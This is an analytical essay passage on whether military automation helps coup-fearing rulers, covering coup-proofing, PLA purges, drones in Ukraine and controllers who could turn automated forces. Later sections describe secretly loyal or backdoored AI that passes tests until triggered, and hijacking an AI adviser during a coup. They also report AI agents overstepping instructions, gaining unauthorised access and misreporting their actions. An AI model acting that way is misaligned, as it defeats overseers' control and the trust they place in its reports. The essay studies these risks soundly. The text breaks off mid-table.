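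Autonomous units would not become attached to a commander, so a ruler could leave a good officer in charge of them for a decade. They also would not desert because of communal ties, as some of Rifaat al-Asad's men reportedly did. But a successful commander could still win admirers among other officers and the public, so a ruler might remove him anyway, as Saddam did with victorious generals after the war with Iran.

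Automation could make rotating commanders less harmful well before it made rotation unnecessary. Machines with the same software behave much the same way for any commander, so a new commander would have less to learn about them, and a ruler could transfer a hundred drones to another officer by changing their access permissions. Supervised autonomy would be enough for this. Remote operation would help less, because the human operators train together and may become attached to their commander.

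Automation would also leave fewer human partnerships for rotation to break up. In the earlier example, four officers have one-year postings and hold one large exercise a year. If they move at random times and war could begin at any moment, there is a one in five chance that all four who took part in the last exercise will still be in place. If software did two of the four jobs, the chance that both remaining officers were still there would rise to one in three, so most wars would still begin with a team that had not practised together.

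### Records of obedience

If every order to a machine left a record, a ruler could monitor his officers' obedience much more closely, though he still could not observe their loyalty. He would know at once, without an informer, if an officer sent armed drones towards the capital. A ruler who knew where each machine was, what it carried and who had given its last order would have less reason to ban live-fire exercises or keep neighbouring brigades from talking to each other.

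Such records require little automation. Advisory software can already record plans and messages, and remotely operated weapons can record each flight and shot. Sensor reports could also reach the ruler without passing through officers who fear punishment for bad news.

Records show what people did, but not what they intend. Plotters can meet in person and hide a plan in a series of routine orders. An officer might move drones to a depot near the palace a few at a time, with a plausible repair request for each. Forethought notes a similar difficulty in monitoring the use of AI systems, because some misuse is visible only across many sessions. Somebody also has to read the records, and the head of the office that does this would have some of the advantages that Nazim Kzar had as Iraq's only security chief in 1973. Commanders who knew that the ruler's men would examine every decision might become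 as cautious as Diem's commanders were in South Vietnam.

Software could also block certain orders. Forethought proposes that different autonomous weapons should answer to different officers, or that a large group of them should act only with several people's approval. Larger changes of objective might require approval from more people. Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI behaving correctly. These proposals are partly meant to restrain heads of state, but a ruler could use the same measures against his officers.

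Counterbalancing also prevents one officer from acting alone, but it keeps the army divided even in battle. With an approval rule, the ruler could let one commander direct all the tanks, guns and drones at the front, and require extra approval only before armed machines entered the province around the capital. If this worked, neighbouring units would no longer have to answer to different commanders.

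Software on a remotely operated vehicle could also enforce the rule, so the units would not have to be autonomous. But the rule would protect the ruler only from weapons that carried the lock. As long as soldiers had ordinary tanks and rifles, he would still have to worry about where those soldiers were and who commanded them.

### The best weapons at the front

Automation could shorten the delays that Quinlivan found in modernising front-line forces, at least for improvements that come from software. A ruler cannot use the same tank to guard Damascus and face Israel at once, but he can copy a better guidance program to every compatible drone in the country almost as soon as he has it. Aircraft, sensors and explosives would still be scarce.

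But a ruler might not want to share the software equally. Quinlivan argues that a parallel military has to believe it can face the regular army. If both had the same drones and programs, the parallel force would lose its advantage, so a nervous ruler might give the front-line forces an inferior version. He would send his best machines to the border only if he was confident that nobody there could turn them against him. He might be confident because the locks were reliable, because autonomous units recognised only his orders, or because he trusted the few people who could change either.

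Automating the guard first might be more practical, because it has to defend only a small area around the centres of power and would need far fewer machines than a whole army. Quinlivan notes that a parallel military lets a regime build larger regular forces for use abroad with greater confidence. With an automated guard in the capital, the ruler might let his human soldiers train together, keep their commanders and receive good equipment. He could also stop holding back his best human troops to protect himself, so they could serve as a proper reserve.

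Talmadge's doubts about relying on a guard would still apply. As the ruler's soldiers improved, his automated guard would have to become stronger, and if it could not keep up, he might restrict the soldiers' training again.

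## Would automated forces fight well for a ruler who distrusts his officers?

Automation could let a ruler buy military competence without creating generals who might overthrow him, but only if the machines work as intended. That requires people to give the software accurate information, test it honestly and let it act in time. Rulers who fear coups have often kept their armies from doing these things.

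### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that relying on AI will make people more important in war. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), explains the reasoning in more detail and divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from what is known, so it includes recognising a tank in a blurred photograph as well as forecasting the weather. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters.

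Suppose a drone's software calculates that a vehicle is 80 percent likely to be a missile launcher. If the vehicle is parked beside a hospital, somebody has to decide whether that is certain enough to justify a strike. Machine learning has made the calculation easy, which makes good data and sound judgement more valuable because the calculation is useful only in combination with them.

Sometimes a commander can make the judgement in advance, for example by ordering machines to fire at anything that crosses a certain minefield. One decision then covers thousands of cases, which tempts leaders to centralise command. This would suit a ruler who trusts nobody. But if the right choice depends on local circumstances, people throughout the force have to keep making judgements. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to be usual in war, and think even a corporal may need to understand a district's politics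 and reprogram a system that has stopped working.

The table applies their scheme to a coup-proofed army. The last column is conjecture.

| Task | Data | Goals | What Goldfarb and Lindsay expect | What distrust could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and administration | Plentiful | Clear | Machines do well | False records of stocks and readiness |
| Intelligence and planning | Plentiful | Disputed | People and machines work together | Services withhold data from one another |
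| Targeting | Sparse | Clear | Machines make dangerous errors | Too few realistic exercises to reveal the errors |
| Strategy and command | Sparse | Disputed | People do better | The ruler keeps decisions to himself |

Distrust would do unusual damage to supply, the task in the first row. Supply should be among the easiest tasks to automate, but only if the records are accurate.

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, adds that commercial AI depends on institutions such as common technical standards and enforceable agreements, which war tends to disrupt. He lists eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, including large sets of past examples, clear feedback and a problem that does not change quickly, and finds that war rarely meets them. He therefore expects military AI to work best in the most bureaucratic parts of an army and in domestic repression,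 where a regime has plenty of surveillance data and clear goals. If he is right, AI may help a ruler watch his officers sooner than it helps him win a war.

### What newer systems change

In 2023, Lindsay could still describe artificial general intelligence as science fiction, and he expected military AI to disappoint as it had for fifty years. AI has improved greatly since then, and as of late 2026, AI agents can carry out long tasks, write and repair complicated software, and follow instructions in ordinary language.

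Some of his eight conditions therefore matter less. One rules out tasks that need long chains of reasoning and broad background knowledge, but current systems do many such tasks well. A ruler also no longer has to reduce his wishes to fixed rules. He could explain at length what he would sacrifice to hold a city, and the software could apply that explanation to a situation nobody had foreseen. Machines could then take over some of what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement.

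The conditions that depend on the enemy have changed much less. AI has made some of its fastest gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer and a system can practise many times, but nobody can rerun a war to see whether another plan would have worked. Enemies also hide, feed false data to the software and change their tactics once they understand what it does well. A more intelligent system might notice the deception sooner, but without reliable information it could not work out how many of a brigade's tanks still run.

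Better software also cannot make a ruler take good advice. If a planning system had recommended a retreat near Dezful in 1982, Saddam might have listened to it more readily than to a general, but engineers who feared him might have built it to recommend what he wanted.

Software repairs are another difficulty. Lindsay revives an objection by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s. Parnas argued that nobody could test the missile defence software realistically before the war it was meant for. Other military software became reliable only because programmers corrected it in the field, sometimes after flying out to a ship by helicopter.

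An AI agent might now make such corrections itself, but a ruler who fears a coup has a reason to forbid them. Someone who can change how a drone recognises targets may also be able to change whom it obeys. If only a laboratory in the capital can alter the software, a unit that meets a new kind of decoy has to wait for an update. Engineers could try to let soldiers update target recognition without letting them change whom the drone obeys, but the ruler would have to trust the engineers' assurance that the separation worked.

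### How distrust could spoil the software

The four practices that Talmadge blames for weak armies could also weaken automated ones.

Officers who fear punishment for bad news would feed false reports to the software. Take a hypothetical plan that needs four brigades, each with a 60 percent chance of being ready. If the software uses 90 percent because of their commanders' reports, it will calculate a 66 percent chance that all four are ready, when the true figure is 13 percent. The error grows with the number of units a plan depends on. A more sophisticated program would produce the same error unless it had another source of information.

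Machines can supply some of that information. A vehicle can record its own faults and engine hours, so a mostly automated force would depend less on honest officers than a human army with planning software would. But somebody would still have to report whether the spare parts in a depot existed, and people could tamper with the sensors.

Limits on exercises would hide the software's weaknesses. As Simmons-Edler and colleagues explain, AI systems often perform much worse outside the conditions in which developers trained and tested them. A program that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. Repeatedly adjusting a system to one test site can even make it worse in places that its training data covered. A ruler who allows only small, scripted exercises far from the capital therefore risks buying software that works well only in those exercises. Simulations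 would help, but developers need realistic trials to discover where a simulation is wrong.

Keeping the services apart would deprive the software of data. A system that looks for enemy ships might need air force radar, navy sonar and satellite images. The ruler could let the software combine all the data and show each commander only what he needed, which would be an advantage over a human staff. But the people who ran the system could then see where every unit was. Combining data is hard even without deliberate obstruction. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) describes how China's early automated command systems were so fragmented that the services could share little information, which prompted a push for common standards in the early 2000s.

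A ruler who insisted on approving every strike would lose much of the speed that automation offers. If Saddam had spent two minutes approving each of the more than 300 air missions at Faw in 1988, the approvals would have taken over ten hours. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) describes the temptation to use AI to run a war from an all-seeing headquarters, and reports experts' view that AI works better when it supports decentralised initiative.

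Centralised approval might give the ruler less control than he expected. A January 2026 essay in War on the Rocks warns of a "triage trap", in which software decides which options reach a commander at all. If a ruler saw only the ten targets that the software ranked highest, its designers would already have narrowed his choices.

### The choice that jamming forces

Suppose jamming has a 5 percent chance of breaking a drone's radio link to its operator in each minute of a 20-minute flight. About 36 percent of drones would still be under control at the end. Replacing the radio link with a cable prevents jamming, but the cable limits the drone's range and can break.

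The ruler therefore has to decide what a machine should do when it loses contact. If it stops or goes home, he keeps control of it, but the enemy can put it out of action by jamming its signal. If it carries on alone, jamming does less harm, but he has to trust it and everyone who programmed it while he cannot call it back. The more he fears a coup relative to defeat, the more inclined he will be to have it stop or go home.

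The ruler faces the same choice with a machine that guards his palace. Plotters with a jammer could disable it if it needs a signal to work, but if it can fight without one, he could not easily call it off after a mistake or a betrayal.

The ruler could try to compromise by letting machines act alone for a limited time and in a limited area. The time limit would work much like competence in the worked model of the guardianship dilemma, since a longer limit would make the drones more useful against an enemy but also more dangerous to him. An enemy who could jam for more than ten minutes would idle drones that had a ten-minute limit, while a one-day limit would give a disloyal commander a day to use them. Limits on area also depend on accurate positioning, and an enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation signals.

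The choice is easier when the front is far from the ruler. He can safely give a lot of autonomy to a drone with a range of 20 kilometres if the front is 500 kilometres from his palace. The choice would be harder for a ruler in Damascus, which is about 60 kilometres from Israeli positions on the Golan Heights, and long-range aircraft would make it harder anywhere.

China is looking for technical ways to keep its links working. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military sent to potential suppliers in 2023 and 2024. The military asked for ways to keep drone swarms communicating and to counter jamming, and for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Links that resist jamming better would let a ruler rely less on autonomy, but he could not know how well they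 worked until an enemy attacked them.

### China's doubts about its commanders

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has been open about its officers' weaknesses. Blasko (2019), in *PLA Weaknesses and Xi’s Concerns about PLA Capabilities*, collects the slogans that the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, uses for them. The "Five Incapables" (2015) describe some commanders as unable to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. The "Three Whethers" (2014) are whether the army will stay under the Communist Party's leadership, whether it can win and whether its commanders are competent. Party leaders were therefore worried about both loyalty and competence.

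These slogans are meant partly to make officers work harder, so they are not a neutral assessment. Blasko also describes units that staged problems in training because their superiors wanted to see some discovered. In *Assessing the PLA's Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC's Goals*, he warns that such self-criticism is subjective and hard to measure.

It is less certain whether the PLA hopes AI will make up for weak commanders. Probasco and her co-authors say it does, and that systems that advise commanders are therefore especially important to it. Later in the same report, they say only that it "may be particularly interested" in such systems for this reason. The requests show what the PLA wanted to buy, but not whether it adopted the products or how well they worked. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, similarly argues that China is using AI war games and planning as a substitute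 for combat experience.

Chinese military writing gives this idea less support. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. It lists the use of advanced AI to address commanders' shortcomings as something to watch for in future. The articles also raise concerns about scarce data and about commanders who do not understand AI, much as Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect.

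For *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles. The number explicitly stating that human commanders have final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so their share of that coverage stayed about the same. *PLA Daily* represents the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, so its articles show the official position rather than what officers or party leaders privately believe. The PLA clearly wants AI to help its commanders. It is plausible, but not established, that its leaders want AI because they distrust those commanders' judgement.

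### Purges and false reports

Xi Jinping, China's leader, has removed many of his most senior officers. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the armed forces with substantial operational experience. By August, only Xi and an officer who had spent his career in discipline inspection remained of the commission's seven members. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the key leadership posts had permanent holders.

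It is not clear that Xi feared a coup. According to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026), the official explanations include corruption and threats to party control, but also damage to the army's ability to fight. Outside analysts disagree about whether Xi was removing political rivals or generals who were holding back modernisation.

Lim argues that the purges could damage the AI that Xi may hope will replace lost experience. Officers who have seen their superiors disappear have reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and their reports could end up in the data that military AI uses. There is some evidence that the leadership worries about false reporting. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", and *PLA Daily* used the term "data fabrication" 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six times in all of 2025. But Lim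 found no article linking political pressure to misreport with bad data for military AI, perhaps because nobody could publish one.

This evidence does not show that false reports have damaged any Chinese system. Lim himself notes that software fed mainly by sensors is much less exposed to them. Many of the requests in the procurement study concern finding ships and submarines, so dishonest officers might do little harm to some of the systems that would matter most in a war with the United States.

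China also differs from the worst coup-proofed regimes. Its party created the army and kept political officers in it, as North Vietnam's did, and North Vietnam still fought well. *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US Army's T2COM, describes how Chinese commanders still share responsibility with political officers. Xi's personal control may be a bigger handicap. *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’*, from the German research institute SWP, finds that his centralisation of decisions conflicts with PLA doctrine, which calls for commanders to act on their own initiative within a superior's plan. Kania, however, thinks that regional commands are training for both central control and local initiative.

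Sources also disagree about whether the services train together. Kania reports that they routinely hold complex joint exercises, especially around Taiwan. Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in July 2025* (2025) infers from the small number of articles about joint training that little takes place, but article counts are indirect evidence. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no combat record to settle the matter.

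### Drone units in Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine offers combat evidence that China lacks, though mostly about machines that still have human operators. Ukrainian drone units have unusual freedom to choose their equipment. They earn points for confirmed strikes and can spend them on drones in an online marketplace. Crews can therefore replace a model that jamming has made useless without waiting for headquarters to learn about the problem. A ruler who feared his officers might not want them to obtain weapons so easily.

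Ukraine also combines information from many organisations. According to *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), software that merged commercial satellite images with secret intelligence helped Ukraine strike Russian positions precisely during the liberation of Kherson in 2022. The software depended on partners willing to share their information.

Automated forces still depend on skilled people. By CSIS's count, each drone hit takes several people. Their skill matters because the enemy keeps changing its jammers and decoys, and the crew has to work out why a drone that worked last month now fails.

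Ukraine's elected government does not appear to organise its army around fear of a coup, so Russia is a closer comparison for a distrustful autocrat. In June 2023, the Wagner mercenary group mutinied and sent an armed column towards Moscow. Yet Russia has decentralised some of its battlefield command. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor* cites the analyst Kateryna Bondar's view that Svod, a Russian digital command system, is less centralised than some systems Western countries have tried to build. The paper attributes the broader decentralisation partly to battlefield pressures that exposed the weaknesses of highly centralised command. Saddam also gave his commanders more freedom after central control failed.

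Russia has relied partly on initiative from below, but in 2024 its defence ministry also set up Rubicon, a drone organisation that develops tactics and hunts Ukrainian drone crews. An autocracy can therefore organise rapid adaptation from the centre, at least if it picks capable people and lets them experiment.

Small drone teams may also worry a ruler less than tank divisions do. A few soldiers with short-range drones, hundreds of kilometres from the capital, could not seize it. A ruler could let them improvise while tightly controlling the commanders of large formations. This would give him skilled small units, but not necessarily the ability to carry out complex operations.

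### Could better systems need less skill?

Skilled people may matter in Ukraine only because today's machines are limited. Guidance software has already made the last stretch of a drone's flight much easier. More capable systems could also make other tasks easier, such as planning an attack or diagnosing a fault.

So far, each improvement has tended to create a demand for new skills. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) predicts that AI agents will change how headquarters work, but argues that officers will have to learn how the agents operate and even how to build them. That need may be temporary, because a system that could explain its plans, find its own faults and teach its users would require much less skill from an officer than 2025 software did.

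Researchers could test whether automation is replacing skill by giving the same system to skilled and unskilled units and seeing whether the gap between them shrinks. Suppose that with older weapons the skilled units hit 60 targets in 100 and the unskilled ones hit 30. If a new system raised these figures to 80 and 70, it would be replacing skill. If it raised them to 90 and 40, it would be helping skilled units more, as the air defences that Biddle and Zirkle studied did. The trials would need an opponent free to jam, deceive and change tactics, and the system's designers would have to be absent.

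Combat could provide further evidence. If machines were replacing skill, each successful strike should require fewer trained people, even after the enemy had adapted. The most convincing case would be a coup-proofed army that kept its restrictions on officers but began to carry out complex operations after it automated. A Gulf monarchy could afford to try this. Researchers would then have to check whether the army fought well only while the supplier's engineers were there, because that would mean it still depended on skilled people.

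## Who could still turn automated forces against the ruler?

An army that fought well only while its supplier's engineers were present would give those engineers power over the ruler. These engineers are among the controllers, the people who can change what automated forces obey or whether they work. A ruler who automated his army would have fewer officers to fear, but he would depend on his controllers as he once depended on his generals, and he would probably understand their work less well.

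### What each controller could do

No state has had to manage such people on this scale, so the table is conjecture.

| Controllers | What they could do | Why the ruler would struggle to check them |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, who build and train the software | Decide whose orders the machines accept and which orders they refuse | Few other people understand the work, and a hidden change may have no effect until a crisis |
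| Holders of access, who keep the credentials and approve orders | Give orders that the machines treat as the ruler's own | A false order can look the same as a genuine one |
| Operators, who set tasks and supervise the machines | Misdirect the machines they run, or do nothing | The ruler learns about many events from their reports |
| Maintainers, who repair and supply the machines | Leave machines unable to move or fight | Machines break down anyway, so sabotage can look like wear |

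An operator might misuse the ten machines he supervises, but a developer's change could reach every machine running the same software. The ruler therefore has most to fear from developers and holders of access, the two smallest groups.

Quinlivan points out that an army endangers a regime by acting against it, while security services can also bring one down by failing to do their job. Controllers of automated forces could do either. For example, a maintainer who left the palace guard's machines unrepaired could help a coup by ordinary soldiers without joining it.

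Rulers usually choose people they trust, but controllers also have to be experts, which narrows the choice. Saddam Hussein's tribe had about 2,400 men aged 20 to 39 in 1988. If one man in 500 could build and check military AI, an invented rate, the tribe could supply about five. A ruler who could find a few dozen reliable relatives to command brigades might not find enough with the skills to run a laboratory. Expertise also makes controllers like Egorov and Sonin's able vizier, since the person who designed the safeguards is the best judge of whether a plot could get round them.

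A ruler can pay and watch a few controllers more easily than many, but relying on a few weakens one of his best protections against a coup, which is that plotters have to talk to one another and an informer could report them. Ten conspirators form 45 pairs who might exchange messages, while two form only one, and a controller who can act alone doesn't have to tell anyone.

A ruler can send someone to check whether a tank brigade has left its barracks, but he needs another expert to check whether a developer has altered the software, and he has to take that expert's word for it. He could use AI to inspect the code, but he would then have to trust whoever controls that AI.

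### Nazim Kzar's plot

A single trusted specialist can endanger a regime, as Iraq's ruling Ba'th party learned in June 1973. Nazim Kzar, who had studied engineering, had run the country's internal security since 1969. He took the defence and interior ministers hostage and planned to kill President Ahmad Hasan al-Bakr when Bakr's plane landed in Baghdad. The plane was late, and Kzar gave up. He killed the defence minister and fled towards Iran, but the regime caught him and executed him on 8 July.

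Quinlivan describes the plot as badly organised and short of political support, but it nearly succeeded because Kzar was the regime's only security chief. A delayed flight seems to have protected Bakr more than any official responsible for watching Kzar did. Quinlivan compares the rival security agencies that followed to many sellers competing for one buyer, with competition helping to keep the agencies loyal and active.

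Someone with sole control of an automated force would have Kzar's advantage and might need fewer accomplices. Kzar had to rely on gunmen, any of whom could have refused or informed on him. Machines that accepted a controller's orders would not refuse or inform on him unless their developers had trained them to.

Like Kzar, such a controller would still lack a following. A coup succeeds only if the rest of the government and the population quickly accept the new ruler, and they might not accept an engineer unknown outside his laboratory. He would probably do better to work with a prince or a general who could claim power in public, but that would give the ruler's informers at least two people to watch. A controller who could not govern might still be able to kill the ruler, so his lack of a following would only partly protect the ruler.

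### Secret loyalties

A developer could also betray the ruler long before the army receives its machines. Forethought uses the term "secret loyalty" for an AI system that appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the most likely beneficiary is an executive of a leading AI company, though an official, an employee or a foreign government might also arrange a secret loyalty.

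In their main scenario, the executive first replaces his engineers with AI systems that openly obey him. He orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same to its successor. Eventually some of these systems design or run weapons. They pass the army's tests and behave normally until the executive orders a coup. A ruler who bought these weapons because he wanted machines loyal only to him would have machines loyal to the executive instead.

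Researchers have trained models that hide their aims until a particular signal or situation arises. Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that this deception was basic and easy to discover. Putting a secret loyalty into a prominent system also took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. The danger increases if AI does most of the development and few people see how a new system is made, or if one company is so far ahead that nobody else can examine its products properly.

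Inspectors looking for a secret loyalty would ideally have access to the model's inner workings, its training data, and the code and records from its development. A company may not want to hand all this to a foreign autocrat. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims a low risk of "deliberately engineered misalignment", meaning that someone has intentionally given a model harmful aims. Even if this is true of Anthropic's models, it does not show whether another developer's systems are safe. The ruler would have to trust the seller's assurances or find inspectors about as capable as the seller's engineers, and those inspectors would then be controllers too.

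A traitor may not need to change whose orders a system follows. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a group of officers breaks into an AI adviser that most of the armed forces use, and uses it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and cannot be stopped. Plotters have always tried to convince undecided officers that the coup has already succeeded, and here they would do so through an adviser those officers trust. This would take only advisory software, so a ruler could face the danger while his army still consisted almost entirely of human soldiers.

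### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Most rulers who fear coups could not build advanced military AI. They would have to buy it, as Niger and the Gulf monarchies bought drones, and would then depend on people abroad for updates, parts and repairs.

A foreign supplier has some appeal for such a ruler because its engineers have no tribe, party or regiment behind them and are unlikely to want his job. The United Arab Emirates could let foreign advisers become competent for much the same reason. But the supplier's government might object to one of the ruler's wars or prefer someone else in his place. It could then press the company to withhold updates just when the enemy had learned to deceive the old software, and the ruler could lose power without a coup.

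Scott Veitch, a legal scholar, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that governments are already becoming customers of technologies they cannot govern. He cites a senior executive of the US software company Palantir, who said in 2021 that the company aimed to become the "central operating system" of the American government. Even the United States might become dependent on a company under its own jurisdiction, and a small autocracy would have much less power over a foreign supplier. But the executive was describing an ambition, which is weak evidence that any supplier could stop an army from fighting.

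Buying from several suppliers would make the ruler less dependent on any one of them. But he would need staff who understood every system, and he might have to accept some products that were not the best available.

### When nobody breaks the rules

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a way to lose control without a traitor. Capture happens when the lawful authorities lose an essential power over important computing, such as the power to stop a program, and have no independent way to get it back. This can happen even if they still own the computers and have the legal right to use that power.

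The paper describes a hypothetical military computing system that five AI agents help run. The government lawfully orders a high-risk program to stop. No agent can restart it alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents can, counting each single agent as a group. They can do so because one agent's permitted action creates the conditions in which another is allowed to restart the program. The agents do not have to be disloyal or agree on a plan. Emergency powers cause the same problem. Different offices approve four such powers, none of which is dangerous alone, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations are.

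Sahoo and Shenk worked through this one design by hand and ran no experiment. Their agents follow fixed rules and cannot learn or plan. The paper therefore shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen.

It is still a useful warning for a ruler who hopes to vet his controllers and their machines one at a time. He might approve each permission for a good reason and still leave a combination that could defeat him. A backup would not help if it relied on the same staff or the same identity-checking system. According to the paper, a faction or a supplier could also keep full control of machines that the lawful authority could no longer stop. The paper's most reliable remedy is a stop order that also covers any replacement for the stopped program, but this sometimes prevents legitimate restarts. In an army, that could leave machines idle when the ruler needed them.

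### Would the machines themselves obey?

The machines themselves might also disobey. *Algorithmic A-Legality* warns that a regime can neither punish nor inspire an AI agent, and that such an agent can only simulate the loyalty, sacrifice and honour that strong states rely on. Veitch concludes that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in human terms, and expects autonomous agents to move, change and multiply too quickly for a state to control.

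But a ruler can rely on machines that feel no loyalty to him, just as he relies on the lock on an armoury door. Veitch's objection matters more in situations that nobody foresaw and no orders cover. A devoted bodyguard may still protect the ruler then, while a machine will do whatever its training has made likely. Whether that matches the ruler's wishes depends on how well the training works, and there is some recent evidence on this.

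In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that company researchers had raised safety concerns during testing. The tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

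The second fault would worry a ruler as much as the first. One of the main reasons he would want automation is that it records every order and action, and those records lose much of their value if the machine's account of its own actions is unreliable. He would need records that the AI could not influence. OpenAI found the problem and held the model back, but a ruler in the middle of a war might not wait.

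Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also overstepped when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. The 21 percent rate comes from one demanding test, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. But an army would also want its machines to attack things, and might remove similar safeguards.

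Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A machine can therefore do serious harm because it mistakes a real setting for a simulated one. A controller might exploit this by convincing loyal machines that an attack on the palace was an exercise.

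These cases also show how hard it is to check a system's past behaviour. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents, but it missed a set of records that contained the fourth. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, so such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic built the models, had the records and could use its own AI to search them, and few rulers would have all these advantages.

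The broadest outside assessment comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic had concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing aims it did not intend (misalignment). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

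If they are right, today's low risk is poor evidence about the risk from an automated army, which would need much greater capabilities. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A ruler's inspectors might also have to judge a system mainly from its maker's description.

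This evidence concerns general-purpose AI agents, most of them in computer security tests, not simple guidance software. It shows agents exceeding their instructions, which is different from taking sides in a struggle for power. Veitch's claim that authoritarian states will be unable to align AI is much stronger than the evidence supports, and so is the assumption that capable machines will do exactly what a ruler tells them.

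Small failure rates matter more in a large force. If each of 100 machines had an independent 1 percent chance of exceeding its orders in a battle, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. One such machine would probably not topple a ruler. But copies of the same model may all make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas soldiers who disobey usually do so for different reasons and at different times. The ruler might therefore see perfect obedience for years and then lose control of the whole force at once.

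### Rival controllers

After Kzar's plot, the Iraqi regime stopped relying on one security service. A ruler could likewise divide his machines among rival controllers. Forethought recommends that armed forces use AI from several independent developers, partly to limit the danger if one developer's AI has a secret loyalty. Using different software would also help protect against hackers. If one developer's AI designed most of an army's machines, it might reuse the same code in them, and a few flaws could let a hacker take over most of the force.

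Dividing a human army makes it less effective in battle. Quinlivan reports that Nizar al-Khazraji, Iraq's chief of staff in 1990, later said the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge. If so, the regular army could hardly have supported the invasion.

Automated forces might avoid some of this loss of effectiveness. Two forces could share the positions of enemy tanks in an agreed format without either being able to give the other orders. Their software could run joint exercises in simulations without the two groups of controllers ever meeting. The ruler could also put both forces under one commander at the front while each group of controllers kept a veto over the use of its own machines in the capital. This is harder with human units, because officers who work together every day can become friends and plot together.

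But the forces would have to rely on each other's data. A disloyal controller could send false positions to the other force, or make an attack on the palace look like a defence of it. A ruler who feared this might restrict what the two forces shared, and they would then fight separately, as Saddam's army and air force did. The controllers would also need to inspect each other's software to check that it was safe, but that access could help them attack it. Without it, they could only watch what the rival machines did, and couldn't tell what else the machines were ready to do.

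Rapid changes would be particularly difficult. When the enemy found a way to deceive one force, that force's developers would have to update its software and test it with the other force's systems. Two teams that distrusted each other would probably take longer to do this than one. The country would also have to divide its best engineers between the two teams. Counterbalancing would probably weaken an automated military less than a human one, especially in operations the forces had practised, but it would still be a handicap against an enemy who kept changing his methods.

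In Sahoo and Shenk's model, dividing the same permissions among more agents gives no protection by itself, because what a group of agents can do depends on its combined permissions. Division helps only if the rules take account of which agent is acting. For example, they could forbid the agent that declares an emergency from using the emergency powers.

Rival automated forces could also fight each other. The Asad brothers had time to settle their 1984 standoff in Damascus in person, but a false alarm might start a battle between automated forces before anyone could negotiate.

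### How much danger from controllers is too much?

The worked model of the guardianship dilemma can include controllers. Let *g* be the chance that a controller seizes the force and removes the ruler, over the same period as the other dangers and independently of them. Then

Survival = (1 − *g*) × (1 − *bc*²) × (1 − *t*(1 − *c*))

With an outside threat *t* of 0.3 and a coup danger *b* of 0.4, the ruler of a human army chooses a competence *c* of 0.42 and survives with probability 0.77. If automation lowers the coup danger to 0.1, he can choose full competence and would survive with probability 0.90, ignoring any danger from controllers. Including that danger, *g*, reduces his chance of survival to 0.90 × (1 − *g*), so automation helps him only if *g* is below about 0.15.

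| Outside threat *t* | Coup danger *b* before and after automation | Survival before | Survival after, if *g* is zero | Automation helps if *g* is below |
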